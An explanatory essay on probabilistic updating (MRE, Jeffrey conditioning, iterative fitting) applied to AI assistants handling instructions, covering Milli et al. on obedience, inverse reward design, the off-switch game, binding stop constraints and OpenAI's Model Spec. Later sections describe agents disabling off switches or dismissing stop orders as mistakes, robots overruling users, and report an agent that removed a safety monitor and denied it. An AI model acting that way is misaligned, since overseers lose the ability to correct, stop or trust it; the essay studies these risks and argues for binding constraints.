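Conditioning gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each, and the average drops to 3. The agent could instead treat the odd roll as an additional constraint, so that the new distribution must satisfy both Q(odd) = 1 and an average of 3.5. The higher odd numbers must then be more probable to keep the average at 3.5. Under MRE, 3 is t times as probable as 1, and 5 is t times as probable as 3. The average is 3.5 when 3t² − t − 5 = 0, which makes t about 1.47 and the three probabilities roughly 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47.

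MRE would also have given 1/3 each if the agent had imposed only Q(odd) = 1 on its prior. The disagreement is therefore about whether the average still counts as a constraint. The mathematical physicist John Baez makes a similar point in a comment on *Conditionalization as I-projection* (2006), a blog post by the philosopher David Corfield. Baez distinguishes a question about a single roll of a die that the agent is sure is fair from one about a die of doubtful fairness that never lands on certain faces and still averages 3.5. Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, defends maximum entropy but also makes the answer depend on the constraint. Conditioning is wrong if the average must be 3.5 both before and after the news, because it breaks that requirement, but otherwise the two rules need not disagree.

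So assigning 1/3 to each odd number is right if the average of 3.5 was the agent's belief about a roll it hadn't yet seen. A fair die averages 3.5 over all rolls and 3 over odd rolls, and the agent has learned that this roll is odd.

The unequal probabilities are right if the average of 3.5 is a requirement that still applies. Suppose a shop manager tells his assistant to give unhappy customers vouchers for a whole number of pounds from £1 to £6, and to keep the average at £3.50. The assistant picks each value equally often. Then the shop runs out of £2, £4 and £6 vouchers. If the assistant keeps picking equally among the rest, the average falls to £3, which breaks the instruction. It should instead give out the £1, £3 and £5 vouchers with probabilities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47. If the manager had only remarked that last year's vouchers averaged £3.50, the assistant would have no average to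 maintain.

Both cases produce the same equation, so the assistant can't tell them apart if it stores only the equation. It also needs to store whether the condition must still hold after new information arrives.

### Two figures in either order

Suppose an assistant believes that half of returned kettles are cracked, that half come back in dented boxes, and that the two usually go together. The manager writes "80% of returns are cracked" and "30% of returns are in dented boxes". If the assistant applies Jeffrey conditioning to each line as it arrives, its final beliefs depend on which line comes first.

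| | Prior | 80% cracked | …then 30% dented | 30% dented | …then 80% cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked, box dented | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Cracked, box intact | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Not cracked, box dented | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Not cracked, box intact | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| All cracked | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All dented | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

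Whichever line comes first, the later line changes the probability that the earlier one set. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two such updates give the same result in either order only if neither changes the probabilities that the other sets. This condition fails here because news of more cracks also raises the probability of a dent.

Some philosophers count this against Jeffrey conditioning, since the order in which news arrives shouldn't matter. Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* traces the complaint to a mistake that Rudolf Carnap pointed out to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The same new evidence should lead to the same final beliefs in either order, but a new probability such as 30% reflects both the new evidence and everything the agent knew before.

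In 1978 Hartry Field showed how to separate the two by recording how much each update multiplies the odds. In the first order, the line about cracks moves the odds of a crack from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4. The line about dents then moves the odds of a dent from about 2.1:1 to 0.43:1, a factor of 0.20. Applying these factors in either order leaves the probability of a crack at 0.63. If the factor for dents comes first, the probability of a dent falls from 0.50 to 0.17 instead of to 0.30. Jeffrey tried to simplify this by using ratios of probabilities instead of odds, but Wagner shows that in one of Jeffrey's examples the probabilities then add up to 441/437 instead of 1 halfway through. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* notes that Pearl's virtual evidence is free of order effects for the same reason as Field's factors.

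Factors also have a drawback, which Daniel Garber pointed out in 1980: repeating an instruction applies its factor again. Suppose the manager pastes "80% of returns are cracked" into three messages. If each copy multiplies the odds by 4, the probability of a crack rises from 0.5 to 0.80, then 0.94, then 0.98. If the line is treated as a constraint, the second copy has no effect. A message model also gives this result if it includes the manager's habit of pasting. After the first copy, the second is equally likely whatever the share of cracked kettles, so its factor is 1.

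For the manager's two lines, a constraint seems the better reading. He is giving shares of all returns, and presumably he means both.

### Solving for both figures at once

If both lines hold, applying each one once leaves one of the figures wrong, whichever goes first. The assistant needs the distribution closest to its prior that satisfies both. It can find this by alternately setting the cracked share to 80% and the dented share to 30%, over and over. The cracked share is 63.2% after the dented share is first set, 78.2% after the second time and 79.8% after the third. Statisticians call this iterative proportional fitting. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published it in 1940 as a way to adjust census samples to known totals.

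The probabilities settle at 0.293 for a cracked kettle in a dented box, 0.507 for a cracked kettle in an intact box, 0.007 for a sound kettle in a dented box and 0.193 for a sound kettle in an intact box. The order no longer matters, because starting with the dents gives the same probabilities.

The procedure finds the MRE solution because every step multiplies the probabilities of all cracked kettles by one number and those of all sound kettles by another, or does the same for dented and intact boxes. The result is therefore the prior times a factor for cracks and a factor for dents, which is the form the MRE formula requires. The steps also preserve the link between the two features, so the odds of a crack are still 16 times higher if the box is dented, as they were in the prior.

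Baez compared each update to a projection, the step from a point to the nearest point on a surface. He suggested that alternating two projections forever might give an answer that didn't depend on their order. Corfield replied that projections using relative entropy commute anyway. The kettles are a counterexample, because applying each projection once gives a result that depends on the order, and only the limit is the same either way.

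### New data

Data is harder to combine with a constraint because it may concern something narrower. In *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, Giffin and Caticha (2007) say the agent should process the old constraint and the new information in turn if the new information makes the constraint obsolete, and impose both at once if the constraint remains valid. They defend MRE's dependence on order, arguing that the same constraints convey different information in a different order.

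Their example is a factory that makes loaded dice of uneven quality. The only thing known is that, on average over the factory's dice, a 2 is twice as likely as a 5. A customer buys one die and rolls it many times. The factory's ratio gives her a prior, but it needn't hold for her die, so she conditions on the rolls and lets the ratio change. A quality engineer instead rolls dice picked at random from the whole output. He is learning about the factory, where the ratio still holds, so his posterior has to satisfy it.

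Both of them use the same formula. If θ stands for a possible set of probabilities for the six faces,

new probability of θ ∝ prior of θ × P(data | θ) × exp(β × f(θ))

where f(θ) is the probability of a 2 minus twice the probability of a 5. The customer chooses β so that f has an expected value of zero before she takes account of the data. The engineer chooses it so that the expected value is zero afterwards.

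The choice can make a large difference. In *Updating Probabilities: An Econometric Example*, Giffin (2007) considers a company that ships boxes of balls numbered 1, 2 and 3. The average number on the balls across all the boxes is 2.3. A sample of 20 balls from one box contains eleven 1s, two 2s and seven 3s, an average of 1.8. The table gives the expected share of each kind of ball when the calculation starts from a uniform prior over all possible mixtures.

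| | 1s | 2s | 3s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 1.83 |
| Constraint first, then sample | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 1.89 |
| Both at once | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 2.30 |

Giffin adopts the last row. But the 2.3 describes all the boxes and the sample came from only one box, so that box is more like the customer's die than the engineer's factory. The second row looks like the right answer for that box under the rule that Giffin published with Caticha.

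The last row would suit a sample drawn from all the boxes. An agent can get the same shares, to two decimal places, with Bayes' rule if it rules out every mixture whose average isn't 2.3, treats the rest as equally likely and conditions on the sample. Giffin and Caticha consider problems of this type beyond the reach of Bayes' rule unless the agent invents an imaginary series of experiments whose average is the expected value. The agent doesn't need to invent one here, because the average describes the company's actual stock.

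The shop's assistant is usually in the customer's position. If a customer returns a kettle with the message "it works, I just don't like the colour", the assistant should start with a 0.8 probability of a crack and lower it by conditioning on the message, even though the manager's line is still true.

### Withdrawing an instruction

If the engineer enters his data first and the constraint second, he gets the same result as if he had imposed both at once. Giffin and Caticha explain that an observation, once made, can't be "un-observed", so no later constraint revises it. But a manager can withdraw an instruction, and neither rule can handle this by updating the assistant's current beliefs.

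Conditioning never raises a probability from zero, so it can't undo a certainty. The server agent that accepted "delete" as certain would remain certain even after the user wrote "sorry, I misread the question". Williamson objects to conditioning because it makes evidence certain for ever, although evidence is fallible. He proposes removing the doubtful item from the current evidence and maximising entropy again.

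A designer can do the same with MRE by making the assistant store its original prior and a list of the constraints now in force. Whenever the list changes, the assistant recalculates its beliefs from the prior. Suppose it has read that 80% of returns are cracked and then reads that 30% are in dented boxes. Its belief about cracks should now depend on whether the first constraint is still in force.

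| Status of "80% of returns are cracked" | What the assistant does | Probability of a crack |
|---|---|---|
| Still holds | imposes both figures on the original prior | 0.80 |
| Was background to news about one batch | keeps its current beliefs and imposes 30% dented | 0.63 |
| Withdrawn as a mistake | imposes only 30% dented on the original prior | 0.38 |

Giffin and Caticha's rule covers the first two rows. They remark that an obsolete constraint may retain "some lingering effect", which is reasonable when the constraint was true of returns in general. If the manager took the figure from the wrong spreadsheet, it should have no effect, and an assistant that had kept only its latest probabilities would have no way to correct its 0.63. When the first constraint stays in force, Giffin and Caticha show that imposing both constraints on the original prior gives the same answer as imposing both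 on the result of the first.

The list should record where each item came from, because a later message can undermine an earlier one without mentioning it. In one of Williamson's examples, an agent relies on a politician's testimony and then learns that all politicians are liars. Similarly, if the manager writes that the warehouse has been miscounting, the assistant has to find every figure the warehouse supplied.

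The choice of original prior also matters, because the assistant keeps returning to it. Williamson's agent starts each time from equal probabilities for every combination of outcomes. Such an agent could see 100 black ravens and still give a probability of 1/2 to the next one being black. Williamson answers that the observations add the constraint that this probability be close to 1, and he leaves the exact figure to statistical theory. An assistant that follows Laplace's rule of succession can condition on the 100 ravens and arrive at 101/102.

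In a message model, a withdrawal is another message to use as evidence. The server agent that treated "delete" as evidence put the probability that the user wants the logs deleted at 0.68, based on 95 genuine replies and 45 mistaken ones. Now the user writes "ignore my last answer". Suppose 60% of the users who replied by mistake notice and write this, and 1% of the others do. Then 27 of the users who write it want to keep their logs and about one wants them deleted, so the probability drops to about 0.03. If the agent had just ignored the "delete" reply, the probability would have returned to the prior of 0.1. The lower figure makes sense, because someone who bothers to take back "delete" probably cares about the logs.

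If the company's software instead sends "ignore my last answer" at the end of every session, the message is equally likely whatever the user wants, and the probability stays at 0.68. The agent would still think the user probably wants the logs deleted, but nobody would be instructing it to delete them. Whether it should obey a correction it disagrees with is a separate question. The list is simpler when the manager has withdrawn a figure as a plain mistake, and it needs no estimate of how often people retract things. The message model is better when the retraction is itself informative.

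### Instructions that conflict

Some apparent conflicts disappear once the assistant works out what each statement describes. Corfield imagines hearing that a die averages 5.9 and that its next roll will be a 1 or a 5. An agent can't impose both conditions on the same distribution, because no distribution over 1 and 5 has an average of 5.9. But the first condition concerns the die and the second concerns one roll. If the agent uses MRE for the average and then conditions on "1 or 5", it gets odds of more than 14,000 to 1 in favour of the 5.

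Some instructions really do conflict. If the manager says that 80% of returns are cracked and the warehouse staff say that 30% of the same returns are, iterative proportional fitting will switch between the two figures forever. Williamson's basic procedure for such cases is to take the largest consistent groups of constraints, allow every distribution that satisfies one of the groups or is a mixture of such distributions, and choose the most even distribution allowed. Here the allowed probability that a return is cracked runs from 0.3 to 0.8, so an assistant that started at 0.5 stays there. He adds that an agent can let an item it trusts more override one it trusts less.

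Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, uses a cruder convention for a formal logic. If the premises can't all hold, all of them are ignored, so that a contradiction doesn't imply everything. In an assistant, the same convention would let a conflict about cracked kettles cancel the instructions about vouchers.

Ranking the instructions doesn't always determine what the assistant should do. Suppose the company's budget still requires vouchers to average £3.50 when the manager writes "only give £1 and £3 vouchers". Those vouchers can't average more than £3. If the budget takes priority, the assistant ignores the manager's instruction and keeps using the £5 vouchers. If the manager's instruction takes priority, the assistant might drop the average and give each voucher half the time, or it might get as close to £3.50 as possible by giving everyone £3.

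Relaxing the lower-ranked instruction gives results between these two. The assistant uses only £1 and £3 vouchers and minimises

D(Q ‖ P) + k × (average − 3.5)²

where k sets how much it cares about missing the target. With k = 0.1, it gives a £3 voucher with probability 0.62, and the average is £2.25. With k = 1, the probability is 0.93 and the average £2.86. Unlike the multipliers in MRE, k doesn't follow from the instructions, so someone has to choose it. And because relaxation always produces an answer, the manager may never find out that his instructions conflict unless the assistant tells him.

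Language models can usually recognise that instructions conflict when asked, but they often don't tell the user while carrying out a task. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two instructions of equal authority to adopt incompatible personas. When asked directly whether both could be satisfied, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. When carrying out a task, they acknowledged it in 22% of responses, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in 42%.

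Which of two conflicting instructions a model follows can depend on how they are delivered. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 scenarios with mutually exclusive instructions and varied only their delivery. When both instructions were in the same message, models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. A manager who moves an instruction from one message to the next could therefore reverse what the assistant does, even though what he wants hasn't changed.

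A later instruction doesn't always replace an earlier one. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) gives an example in which a user wants a summary of the morning's emails without the senders' names, for privacy, and later makes a request that conflicts with this. If that request were "who wrote about the deadline?", the most natural reading would be that the user wants an exception for one name. The assistant should answer and still leave the names out of tomorrow's summary.

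When no reading is clearly the best, the assistant can ask. *ConInstruct* (2025) distinguishes models that point out a conflict and request clarification from those that resolve it on their own, and also records when a model asks about instructions that don't conflict. Needless questions waste the user's time, but the assistant can weigh that against the harm of a wrong guess. If a wrong guess would be twenty times as bad for the user as having to answer a question, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above one in twenty. That threshold could be higher for vouchers, and should be far lower for deleting a server's logs.

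## Treating orders and corrections as evidence of what people want

A user may give the wrong answer when an assistant asks what she wants. The server agent assumed that users reply wrongly 5% of the time, whatever the question. But people take more care when a mistake would do them more harm, so an order to delete a year's records is usually better evidence of what someone wants than an order to change a font.

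### Orders from people who make mistakes

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, put this idea into a model of a person supervising a robot. Both want what is best for the person, but only she knows what that is. At each step she orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. She is "noisily rational", which means that she sometimes gives a bad order, but the worse the order, the less likely she is to give it. If V(a) is how much action a is worth to her, then

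P(she orders a) = exp(V(a) / β) / (sum of exp(V(b) / β) over all possible actions b)

The number β sets how error-prone she is. If β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and if it is very large, she orders almost at random.

The model of the person uses maximum entropy. Her formula is the MRE solution with a uniform prior, where V replaces f and 1/β replaces λ. The robot takes her formula as its message model and conditions on the order it receives, without using MRE itself.

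For example, a user tells her assistant to book the 7 a.m. train to a meeting. The train she really prefers is worth 4 to her and the other one, at 9 a.m., is worth 0. From what it knows of her, the assistant had given a probability of 0.9 to her preferring the later train. If β is 2, she orders the right train with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or 0.88. The probability that she prefers the early train is then

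0.1 × 0.88 / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12) = 0.45

so the assistant would do slightly better to ignore her and book the 9 a.m. If β is 1, she orders the wrong train only 2% of the time. The probability rises to 0.86, and the assistant should do as she says.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers preferences in this way does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, because obeying is always one of its options and it picks the option with the highest expected value. They also prove that the best robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. The "only if" part needs a long run of varied decisions, because for a single order the two robots can behave identically even if she sometimes errs, as they do in the train example when β is 1. Over many orders, the robot learns her preferences well enough to catch her mistakes. If she errs more often, the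 robot eventually gains more from disobeying her, but it takes longer to learn her preferences because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

The gain from overruling the user may be small. When β is 2, an assistant that always books the 9 a.m. earns her an average of 3.60, and one that always obeys earns her 3.52. The 3.60 figure depends on the assistant's prior of 0.9 being accurate. If she actually prefers the early train half the time, always booking the 9 a.m. earns her only 2, while obeying still earns her 3.52.

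### When the assistant has the wrong model of the person

Milli and colleagues used simulations to test how much a wrong model matters. At each step the robot chose among 10 actions, each with 10 features, and an action's value was a weighted sum of its features. The researchers drew the features and the person's weights from normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and set β to 2. When the robot's model included all 10 features, it did better than a blindly obedient robot, and it obeyed less over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

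They then changed which features the robot knew about. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and still did better than if it had always obeyed. A robot whose model lacked some relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than if it had always obeyed.

A hotel booking shows why missing features are harmful. Suppose an assistant thinks a user cares only about price, but doesn't know whether she likes to save money or to spend it. If she likes to save, the cheapest of three rooms is best, and if she likes to spend, the most expensive is. No preference about price alone makes the middle-priced room best. So when she orders that room because it has a bath, the assistant concludes that she has made a mistake and books one of the others. If its model had included baths, the assistant could have made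 sense of the order.

One protection is to estimate her preferences by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the preferences that make her orders most probable and ignoring the prior. In the train example, an assistant that did this would book the 7 a.m. Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum likelihood robot obeys a person's first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences would. The maximum likelihood robot also acts the same way if it has the wrong value of β, whereas the Bayesian robot's actions can change, as they did between β = 1 and β = 2. With β set to 1, this method is the same as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 as a way to infer goals from behaviour.

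A maximum likelihood robot can also check its own model. For example, it can obey its first ten orders and work out for each whether it would have obeyed that order had it been the only one. With an adequate model, it would nearly always have obeyed, so if it often would not have, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots that lacked features and did not worsen the others' results in the long run.

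The check can't detect every kind of error. Noisily rational people make random mistakes, but real people also repeat the same mistake. A user who orders early trains every week may like them, or may underestimate each time how tired she will be. More such orders won't help the assistant tell which. For this reason, the forum post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, and that almost the whole problem lies in the assumed link between behaviour and preferences.

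Its example is an AI system that assumes people are noisily rational and considers giving someone heroin. If the system can predict that she will then ask for more, its assumption implies that she wants it. One commenter replies that an agent that maximises expected reward under its own prior can't plan to push its beliefs in a convenient direction, because it satisfies the expected-posterior condition. The commenter accepts that the agent could still misread her requests and act on the misreading. Consistent updating therefore removes one motive for harming her, but she could still end up addicted.

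### A written goal as a clue to the real one

People often give an AI system a goal in the form of a score, or reward, for it to maximise. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat this score as evidence too. They assume that the designer had certain situations in mind when she wrote it and wanted the system to behave well in those. The likelihood of a written reward r, if her true reward is w, is

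P(r | w) ∝ exp(β × average true value, under w, of the behaviour that r produces in the training environment)

Here a larger β means a more reliable designer, the opposite of its meaning in the formula for orders. The system combines this likelihood with a prior over true rewards and conditions on r.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive into lava. With inverse reward design, the robot instead considers other rewards she could have meant. On her test maps, a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that doesn't, so her written reward is no evidence either way, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay at their prior.

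The same reasoning applies to the shop. Suppose the manager gives his assistant a point for every complaint it closes on the day it arrives. He tested this rule on a month of complaints, all about cracked or leaking kettles. Then a customer writes that her kettle gave her an electric shock. The manager's sample had no complaints about shocks, so he would probably have written the same rule whether or not he wanted the assistant to close them quickly. The rule is therefore weak evidence of what he wants here, and the assistant should fall back on what it knows about shops and electric shocks, and pass the message to a person.

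Uncertainty about the true reward makes no difference unless the robot accounts for it when planning. If the robot thinks that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, the average is zero, and a robot that maximises the average will cross it to save a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible rewards from its posterior and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

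They tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the harder versions, the robot had no label for lava and only 50 raw measurements for each square. The designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than robots that maximised the written reward, even without a label for lava. The task was much harder for every method when the designer based her reward on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for a target.

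As with orders, maximum entropy is part of the model of behaviour. The designer expects the robot to choose among routes according to a maximum entropy distribution, in which better routes are more likely. Maximum entropy also makes the likelihood easier to approximate. To calculate it exactly, the robot would have to work out how it would have behaved under every reward the designer might have written. An approximation that takes less computation is to pretend that she demonstrated β good routes instead of writing a reward, and to apply maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to those routes.

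This method makes the robot avoid everything its designer didn't foresee, so it will avoid lava but also what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect that the best way for the robot to use its uncertainty is to ask the designer further questions. The robot also needs a prior that includes something close to her true reward, just as the hotel assistant needed to know about baths.

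### The off-switch game

A correction can come after a system has chosen a plan. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent would want to let a person stop it. The agent has a plan worth U to the person, but doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the agent off.

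Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. If the agent acts at once, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it does nothing, it gets 0. If it defers to someone who allows the plan exactly when it is good, it gets +10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 6. Deferring is therefore worth 6 more than doing nothing, the next best option.

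Now suppose the agent is wrongly certain that the plan is worth +10. It expects 10 whether it acts or defers, so it gains nothing by deferring. If it thinks there is any chance that the person will stop a good plan by mistake, it prefers to act. The table shows how the agent would value each choice. In the last column, the person stops 5% of good plans and allows 5% of bad ones.

| Agent's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Do nothing | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone wrong 5% of the time |
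|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for an agent than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks its plan could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the agent free information, and an agent that updates by conditioning never has a reason to avoid it.

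An agent can learn from a person's choice to stop or allow its plan only if that choice depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning were equally likely to stop good and bad plans, the agent would learn nothing by waiting to see whether it struck. An agent also shouldn't always defer to someone with poor judgement. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

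Designers should not simply make agents very unsure of what people want, because an agent has to decide which plan to propose, and one with no idea what people want will propose bad ones. In the paper's simulations, the agent produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

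Another limitation is that the person is the agent's only source of information. If the agent could find out by other means whether the plan was good, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

### The case for binding constraints

An agent that is 99% sure that its plan is good would rather act than defer to a person who is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose it has started, and the person tells it to stop. If it treats the order as evidence, the probability that the plan is bad rises from 0.01 to 0.16. The agent still expects +5.2 from carrying on, so it will carry on if it can. If an agent treats orders only as evidence and is confident enough in its plan, it can dismiss any order as a mistake.

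A binding constraint prevents this. The agent has to stop when an authorised person says so, and may then do whatever it thinks best among the actions that remain. It can still believe with probability 0.84 that the plan was good, and tell her so.

If the agent's 99% confidence is justified, the constraint lowers the average value per plan by 0.3, from 9.7 to 9.4. If the right figure was 60%, the constraint raises the average by 7.3, from −2 to 5.3. So a designer should impose the constraint if she thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that the agent is this overconfident.

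A supporter of pure inference can reply that the agent should include that 4% in its own calculation, and that it would then defer without any constraint. That is correct, but it relies on the agent's judgement about how far to trust its own judgement. An agent with the wrong model of people may also misjudge how likely that model is to be wrong. It is also far easier for a designer to test whether an agent stops on command than whether its probabilities are right.

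Milli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In the long term they want robots to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but in the meantime they think it is crucial for robots to err on the side of obedience. They also suggest that a robot obey blindly with a probability that shrinks towards zero as it gains experience.

An agent bound by constraints still has to infer that a message is an order to stop and that it comes from someone entitled to give one. Constraints can also be badly written, since someone who forgets about lava when writing a reward can just as easily forget it when writing a list of prohibitions. Constraints are therefore most useful where the right action depends little on the details of the case, as with stopping, or where a mistake would be irreversible.

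### Updating moral beliefs within fixed limits

A more ambitious design would constrain both what a very capable AI system does and what it believes about morality. The system would spread its probability over many moral theories and update by minimum relative entropy on new arguments, experiences and expressed preferences, so that it never became more certain than this evidence required. Fixed limits on its actions would forbid it from permanently closing off options, manipulating people's moral opinions, stripping anyone of basic rights or removing people's ability to overrule it.

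This approach is appealing because people can build the system without first settling what is right. MRE rules out a theory only if a constraint requires it, so later arguments can make an unpopular theory credible again.

But MRE's problems with conditional information would also arise in ethics. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.5 to animals having rights, and 0.5 to those rights forbidding farming if animals have them. Philosophers then persuade it that the second probability should be 0.75. As in the Judy Benjamin problem, MRE would lower the probability that animals have rights from 0.5 to 0.467. A moral view would therefore become less probable whenever its defenders worked out one of its details. A designer could prevent this by holding the probability of the view fixed, as with the billing messages, but would have to know in advance which arguments should leave it unchanged.

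Treating arguments as evidence avoids this drift, but the system needs to know how likely people are to find an argument convincing when its conclusion is false, and nobody has good figures for that. With either rule, the system also needs a record of its updates, like the shop assistant's list of constraints, so that people can reverse mistaken updates.

The limits on action contain moral judgements. A rule that protects basic rights, for example, has to specify whose rights and which ones. Because later updates won't change these limits, there should be few of them, and only ones that people with very different moral views could accept.

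### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, combines firm limits with inference about what people want. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI explains that its models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on faithfulness to human intent. Instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value, but not the only one.

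According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new subsection of the updated spec explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what someone intends. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already distinguished root-level rules from defaults that developers or users can override. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), finds that this hierarchy has hardly changed. He describes the levels as differing in how much it takes to override them, which amounts to three ways of responding to evidence about what a user wants.

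| Level | What a user can do | Role of evidence about her wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Root-level rule | nothing | cannot override the rule |
| User-level principle | override it explicitly | has to be an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | override it implicitly | can come from context |

The new Spec warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that only follows instructions literally fails in cases nobody foresaw. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own. If a user asks the model to send an angry email, it can point out what she may have overlooked and give her a chance to reconsider. But even if the model predicts that she will regret the email, it shouldn't act as if she has already decided not to send it.

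The Spec differs here from Milli and colleagues' best robot. Suppose the model thinks there is a 70% chance that she will regret the email, and that the regret would harm her as much as sending it would otherwise benefit her. The robot would not send it. Under the Spec, the model treats the 70% as a reason to ask her, and sends the email if she still wants it sent. This loses a little expected value whenever the prediction is right, but the user doesn't have to rely on the model's account of her preferences, which she can't inspect.

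The Spec extends the same approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI, including those in the Spec itself. A model should read the document the way a reward is read in inverse reward design, as a guide to what OpenAI meant. The danger is that a model allowed to look for the purpose behind a rule can also find reasons why the rule doesn't apply to it. To counter this, the Spec asks the model to obey both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and forbids it to get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. It also tells the model to support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down, and to report any disagreement with their decisions.

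One root-level rule, a particularly clear constraint on action, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task shows signs of being a simulation or a test. A model that is 99% sure it is in a test can keep that belief, but it has to handle the files it is working on as if they belonged to someone. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. He also regrets that the same revision moved a related principle, on controlling and communicating side effects, from root level to user level.

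His main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples are too easy, because every consideration in them supports the same answer. Alice's test maps have the same weakness. If the letter of an instruction, its spirit and the context all favour one action, a model could choose that action by following any of several rules, so the example doesn't show it which rule to follow when they conflict. A more useful example would involve a user whose instruction is clear, whose past conversations suggest she wants something else, and who can't answer a question before the deadline.

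Even a well-written limit works only if the model follows it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

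## Building a specification into a language model and testing how it updates

A company can train a language model to follow a specification or put the specification in the prompt. Training often uses a reward for each text the model might produce. This reward usually comes from a second network that predicts which of two replies people will prefer.

### Reward training with a KL penalty

If only the average reward counts, the best possible model produces the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. If P(x) is the original model's probability of producing text x, Q(x) is the new model's and r(x) is the reward,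 training tries to maximise

average of r(x) under Q − β × D(Q ‖ P)

A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. To find the best Q, define

Q\*(x) = P(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z, where Z = sum of P(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(Q\*(x) / P(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(x) turns the quantity to maximise into

β log Z − β × D(Q ‖ Q\*)

The first term is the same for every Q, and the relative entropy is zero only when Q equals Q\*, so Q\* is the optimum.

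Q\* has the form of the MRE solution, with the reward as f and 1/β as the multiplier λ. In MRE, the agent solves for the λ that gives f the average set by the constraint, whereas in reward training the designer chooses β, which determines the average reward. Q\* is the closest model to the original among all those with that average reward.

Suppose the shop's assistant has three possible replies to a customer with a cracked kettle. A curt reply earns a reward of 0, an apology earns 1, and an apology with a refund offer earns 2.

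| | Original | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt reply | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Apology | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Apology and refund offer | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
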